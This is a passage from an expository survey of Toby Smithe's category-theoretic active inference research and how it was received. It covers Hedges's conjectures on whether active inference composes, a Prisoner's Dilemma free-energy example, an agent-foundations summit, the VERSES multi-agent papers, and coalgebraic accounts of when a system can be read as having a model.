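### Whether active inference composes

Four months before *Structured Active Inference* appeared, Jules Hedges, one of Smithe's closest collaborators, argued in the CyberCat Institute post *Passive Inference is Compositional, Active Inference is Emergent* (2024) that an important part of active inference does not compose. The post is identifiable as Hedges's because he describes *The Compositional Structure of Bayesian Inference* in it as a paper by Smithe "with Dylan Braithwaite and me". It grew out of a talk on work in progress with Smithe, and Hedges attributes its main conjectures to both of them.

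Hedges starts with two fixed, correct prediction channels, φ followed by ψ. Each has an approximate inverse with adjustable parameters. The inverse of ψ can be trained on its own, given the prior that φ passes forward. The inverse of φ depends on the inverse of ψ, because it receives information about the world only through that inverse. If the inverse of ψ is trained to convergence first, and the inverse of φ second, the pair converges to the exact inverse of the whole chain. Hedges calls this passive inference. He and Smithe conjecture that it also works when both inverses train at the same time, which would allow the computation to run in parallel.

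In the active case, the system also learns the prediction channels. Whenever φ changes, so does the prior it passes to ψ, and with it the correct inverse of ψ. Hedges and Smithe conjecture that such a system can fail to reach true beliefs even when its environment stays the same. Hedges hopes the interaction between components might also produce something useful, perhaps even intelligence and creativity, but says nobody yet knows how it behaves.

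One objection to the negative conjecture is that if the prediction channels converge to the correct ones, the target for the inverses eventually becomes almost fixed, and continued training should bring them close to it. The failure would persist only if the prediction channels kept changing or converged to the wrong ones. Converging to the wrong ones is quite possible, because the channels learn from inferred causes, so a bad inverse can lead to bad predictions.

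In his thesis, Smithe constructed cilia for a class of models with Gaussian noise. These cilia adjust their predictions as well as their estimates, using a rule that resembles Hebbian learning, in which the connection between two neurons changes with the correlation in their activity. He proved that connecting two of these learners gives the same dynamics as building one learner for the composite model. The learning rules therefore compose, but the theorem does not establish whether they lead to true beliefs, so the conjecture remains open. Smithe considered it a defect that the predictions and estimates adjusted at the same speed, since synapses change more slowly than neural activity. If the predictions changed more slowly, the inverses would have time to catch up, which might ease the problem Hedges describes.

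*Structured Active Inference* does not contradict Hedges either, because it guarantees only that joining agents yields another agent in the sense of Definition A1. It leaves open whether agents that each minimise free energy form a whole that does. In general they do not, at least if the free energy of the whole is the sum of its members'. Consider the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3 for defecting alone, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. To turn the payoffs into goals, let each prisoner expect an outcome with probability proportional to e raised to the payoff. Both see the outcome exactly, which makes free energy equal to surprise:

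| Outcome | First prisoner | Second prisoner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1.44 | 1.44 | 2.88 |
| Only the first defects | 0.44 | 3.44 | 3.88 |
| Only the second defects | 3.44 | 0.44 | 3.88 |
| Both defect | 2.44 | 2.44 | 4.88 |

Each prisoner lowers their own free energy by 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. So both defect, and their total free energy is the highest in the table. Tull and colleagues' theorem about lowering free energy component by component does not help here, because each defection raises the other prisoner's free energy by 2.

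Agents combine better when their expectations fit together. In *Polynomial Life*, Smithe sketched a model of how an organism takes shape, in which each cell expects the concentration of a signalling molecule that it would sense in its proper place. The cells settle into the target pattern by lowering their own free energy, because their priors were chosen to be consistent. *As One and Many* (2024) adds that a collective of active inference agents can form a larger agent with its own generative model if it maintains a Markov blanket around the group.

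Smithe had seen part of the difficulty in 2021. He had a method for building a corporation's generative model from the models of its members, but at the end of his talk he listed the internal model and goals of such a composite among his open questions. An engineer can specify those goals in the manager agent. The manager could lead the two prisoners to cooperate by changing what each observes, but only if the engineer designed it to do so.

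## Reception in active inference and agent foundations

In May 2021, shortly before his ACT talk on bodies and boundaries, Smithe presented his theory to AI safety researchers at an online summit called "Finding the Right Abstractions". David Spivak organised it with Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant, two researchers in agent foundations, the branch of AI alignment that studies what agents, goals, models and abstractions are. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, paid for it. According to Joseph Hirsh's *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*, the event grew out of exchanges between the Topos Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley. The organisers thought safety research lacked good mathematical versions of its central concepts, such as agency and control, and that category theorists might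 supply them.

### Preferences as strong beliefs

Smithe told the summit that strong prior beliefs can serve as preferences, an idea he also used in *Polynomial Life*. His example was a system that moves to keep its temperature within an acceptable range.

The narrower the system's prior over temperature, the more it reduces its surprise by moving from a hot spot to a cooler one. Suppose it expects temperatures to follow a normal distribution with mean 20°C and standard deviation σ. Its surprise at a temperature T then exceeds its surprise at 20°C by (T − 20)²/(2σ²). At 25°C the excess is 12.5 if σ is 1°C, but only 0.5 if σ is 5°C.

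Storing a preference as a belief also means that learning can erase it. The ways Smithe lists for a system to improve its performance include revising its model and changing its shape. If learning can alter the temperature prior, a system that spends a month at 25°C can lower its surprise by coming to expect 25°C, and it then loses its original preference. An engineer who wants the preference to last has to protect that prior from learning.

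Smithe also speculated about constraining behaviour with logic. He suggested that a system's picture of the world might be a topos, a kind of category with its own internal logic, in which the truth of a statement can depend on location. Locations would be objects and actions would be arrows between them, so finding a route would be like finding a proof. The internal logic might then restrict which states the system could aim for. He presented this as an open question. Three years later, in *Structured Active Inference*, he treated actions as arrows but still only outlined the logic.

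The safety researchers had their own accounts of abstraction. John Wentworth proposed that an abstraction keeps the information that remains relevant far away. For example, the temperature of a gas still matters at a distance where the positions of its molecules do not. For Smithe, finding the right abstractions meant finding good explanations, which are usually reusable because they compose. He gave the Bayesian lens as an example. He did not work out how the two ideas relate, and his closing slides list the comparison with other accounts among the remaining work.

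Hirsh, a category theorist who recorded the summit for the organisers, called the lecture "an ambitious mathematical portrait" of the structures that might describe an agent. He had more doubts about the conversations between lectures. When a safety researcher talked about controlling AI, a category theorist might ask whether a thermostat controls the temperature of a room or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh sympathised with such questions, but he could see why they would frustrate someone working on an important problem. In most of the conversations he witnessed, he did not hear the category theorists explicitly try to offer tools after raising such questions.

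This complaint was about category theorists at the summit in general, but Hirsh listed the lectures by Smithe, Garrabrant, Spivak and Baez among those that did propose mathematical structures. He suggested a further summit, "Testing the Right Abstractions", to find out whether any of these structures worked.

### The VERSES papers

Smithe co-authored two papers with prominent active inference researchers, but only one makes much use of his mathematics. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead et al., 2022) sets out a plan for networks of people and machines that share parts of their generative models. Smithe is one of its 20 authors, and VERSES funded the work.

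Friston and colleagues use the example of an elephant in a dark room. One person feeling around will eventually find a tail, some legs and a trunk, and work out what is there. Six people can do it faster by telling one another what they feel, provided they share the concepts of trunk and leg and a language for them. Friston and colleagues want AI systems to pool evidence in the same way, by sending one another probabilities about parts of a common model.

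They also observe that intelligent things tend to consist of simpler intelligent things. Smithe's theorems give rules for composing models, but the plan does not use them. It mentions category theory once, as one of three formalisms suited to a stage of AI development called "sophisticated intelligence", and none of the 161 works in the main bibliography is by Smithe.

The plan's approach to safety also differs from that of his later work. Friston and colleagues expect explicit generative models to make AI easier to inspect, and they hope that agents that can take one another's perspective will coordinate better. In 2024, Smithe instead proposed checking an agent's plans and goals before it acts. Perspective-taking alone is a weak safeguard, since a fraudster also benefits from understanding the victim. Friston and colleagues themselves warn against ecosystems that come to resemble predators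 and prey.

*Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* (Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues, 2024) relies much more on Smithe's mathematics. Smithe is the third of its six authors, and its bibliography includes *Polynomial Life*. The paper appeared ten weeks before *Structured Active Inference* and already describes an agent as a generative model on a polynomial interface p, with a control system on the dual interface [p, y].

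In Edmund Husserl's philosophy of time, a protention is an implicit anticipation of what comes next, such as a listener's sense of where a melody is going. Albarracin and colleagues want to explain how members of a group come to share such anticipations. They start by giving every agent a model of the whole group, so that each predicts the others' actions as well as its own.

Suppose two people are carrying a table. Each can feel whether it is level or tilted, and can raise, lower or hold one end. One person's model has the interface 2y³, with two observations and three actions. The joint interface is 4y⁹, with four joint observations and nine joint actions. Its dual is 6561y⁴, because 9⁴ = 6,561 rules assign a joint action to each joint observation. Each person's controller chooses among all of these rules, so each agent can represent a plan for the whole group. But the pair can carry out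 only 9 × 9 = 81 of the rules without communicating, because every other rule makes at least one person's action depend on what the other feels.

Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in this part of the theory makes the agents' beliefs agree. For that they use sheaves, which combine local pieces of data that match where they overlap. Two hikers who map neighbouring valleys, for example, can join their maps into one if the maps match along the ridge in between, but otherwise they first have to settle the difference. Similarly, agents whose world models fit together can have a common picture of the world, or "consensus topos". Smithe had raised this problem at the summit, where he asked how to compare the "internal universes" of different systems and what obstructs consensus.

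Agents can share a picture of the world without sharing goals. The models that have to fit together describe how the world changes and what the agents will observe, while the agents' preferences are separate data. Two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma could agree completely about the game and still both defect. Agents could also agree on a false picture. Albarracin and colleagues do not yet offer a specific, testable model, and they leave a demonstration of consensus-building to later work.

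### Readers and students

In *Notes on Compositional Active Inference 1*, Venner (2022), who had not collaborated with Smithe, describes finding Smithe's paper almost by accident on a web page that Capucci maintained. Venner set other work aside to read it because it was so close to Venner's own research.

The most organised effort to study Smithe's work came from the Active Inference Institute, which runs courses and livestreams on active inference. Its *Introduction to Category Theory applied to Active Inference, Adventure Mode* (2023) is a syllabus for people who want to read active inference papers that use category theory. The main texts are Smithe's thesis and *The Joy of Abstraction*, an introductory book by the mathematician Eugenia Cheng. Three livestreams about the thesis, in May and June 2023, accompany the syllabus.

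Students first read Chapters 2 to 6 of the thesis without the formulas, definitions or proofs, then return to them after learning some category theory. The syllabus allots half of the effort to category theory and a fifth to connecting it with active inference. A first pass takes about ten months, and a deeper one a year or two. The Institute described the syllabus as a prototype that nobody had yet taught. The syllabus is good evidence of interest in the thesis and of how much someone in active inference would have to learn before they could use or criticise it.

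On 12 August 2024, Smithe presented *Structured Active Inference* in the Institute's MathStream series. Andrius, the reader who had objected to the lack of a real-world example, compared the paper to shopping for a new home that the shopper has never seen. He admitted he had not understood all the mathematics. He thought the paper might yield a few helpful ideas but would have little to do with a real-life model of active inference.

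Smithe did have the bicycle problem in mind. But a modeller can often imitate changes in an agent's available actions by keeping a fixed list and giving the unavailable ones no effect. A worked example in which type-checking the agent's plans made a practical difference would have largely answered Andrius.

### The ACT2Infer workshop

A month after the session, Smithe took part in a workshop in Berkeley that brought together specialists in applied category theory and active inference. The page for the Topos Institute's *ACT2Infer* (2024) lists ten participants, including the organisers, Sophie Libkind and David Spivak. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, funded the workshop. The discussions ranged from toy models of active inference to governance and identity.

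In *Two takeaways from ACT2Infer* (October 2024), Libkind gave her main conceptual takeaway as "a polynomial functor account of active inference". Smithe had published such an account that June and had attended the workshop, so he may well have influenced hers. However, her abstract does not mention him, and Spivak is another likely source.

Two years earlier, in *Dynamic Interfaces and Arrangements*, Spivak (2022) had suggested to the Active Inference Institute that interfaces might correspond to Markov blankets. His example was the video call he was speaking on, where the software passes one person's outputs to the others as inputs, and muting someone changes those connections. Libkind's account belongs to the same body of work as Smithe's, but her abstract does not show that she was extending his version.

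### Agents with models and systems that seem to have them

In February 2025, Smithe told Baez that he had "a fairly neat story about what an 'agent' is" and referred him to *Structured Active Inference*. Baez replied that, for his blog post, he was more interested in which organisations were hiring category theorists than in the details of their work, and nobody else in the discussion asked about Smithe's story.

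Manuel Baltieri, Martin Biehl, Matteo Capucci, Simon McGregor and Nathaniel Virgo, working in various combinations, have been developing a different approach to the same question, also using mathematics related to category theory. Whereas Smithe builds an agent out of a generative model and a controller, they start with a system that may have no visible model inside it and ask when an observer can interpret it as having one.

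For example, suppose a box has two counters that both start at 1. It adds 1 to the first counter each time a coin lands heads, and 1 to the second each time it lands tails. The box contains no probabilities, but an observer can interpret the two counts as the parameters of a beta distribution, which represents a belief about the coin's bias. This works because Bayes' rule updates such a belief by adding 1 to the matching parameter. When the counters read 7 and 3, the observer can say that the box expects heads with probability 0.7. A second observer might add 5 to each count before interpreting it, and conclude that the box expects heads with probability 0.6. Both interpretations are consistent with Bayes' rule at every step, so the workings of the box do not determine which belief it has.

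*A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (Baltieri et al., 2025) takes the view that the brain does not contain a generative model, but that its states change in a way that can be interpreted as updating beliefs under one. The paper mainly asks how closely the model has to resemble the environment. It looks for equivalence in behaviour, meaning that the model and the environment produce the same observations over time, whereas many treatments of active inference suggest that the model must reproduce the environment's structure. It defines this equivalence precisely using coalgebras, a general mathematical description of systems that have states.

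Suppose four rooms form a ring and are alternately red and blue. An agent that senses only colour can predict everything it will see using a model with two states, red and blue, although the environment has four. If one red room smells of food and the agent can smell it, two states are no longer enough. How much structure the model needs therefore depends on what the agent can observe.

An older version of this dispute concerns Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 "good regulator theorem", according to which every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Friston and colleagues, including Smithe, take it to mean that a system must contain structures that mirror whatever it can control. In a 2025 paper on embodied agents, Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and Capucci reach a weaker conclusion about what the system contains. If a system regulates successfully, an observer can interpret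 it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, though the beliefs may be trivial.

McGregor, Virgo and a co-author applied similar thinking to goals in the same year, with support from PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. They built on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, and asked when a system's outward behaviour is consistent with pursuing a goal.

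The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same system. Under Smithe's definition, a lift controller that never revises its beliefs can count as an agent whose model includes an informative door sensor. An observer who requires updates to agree with Bayes' rule could not attribute that model to the controller, because the sensor's readings should change its beliefs. The observer could still attribute a model in which the readings carry no information.

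The coalgebraic paper does not discuss Smithe's agents in its account of active inference, and Baltieri and his co-authors leave other theories of systems outside its scope.

There appears to be little direct discussion of Smithe on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where agent foundations researchers publish much of their informal work. The arguments there are mostly about the free-energy principle itself. In the discussion of *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, for example, one participant finds it "utterly unhelpful" to think of certain feedback systems in terms of active inference. Another answers that control theory works well for systems that people design, but gives a very incomplete picture of brains and transformers, which are "grown and trained". They disagree about when active inference is useful, and neither criticizes Smithe's mathematics.

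In AI safety, Smithe's definition of an agent is easier to apply to designed systems than to trained ones. An engineer who builds an agent from scratch can write down its generative model and controller. Someone studying a trained neural network would first have to find them in the network, or show that it can be interpreted as having them, which is the problem Baltieri, Virgo and their colleagues are working on.
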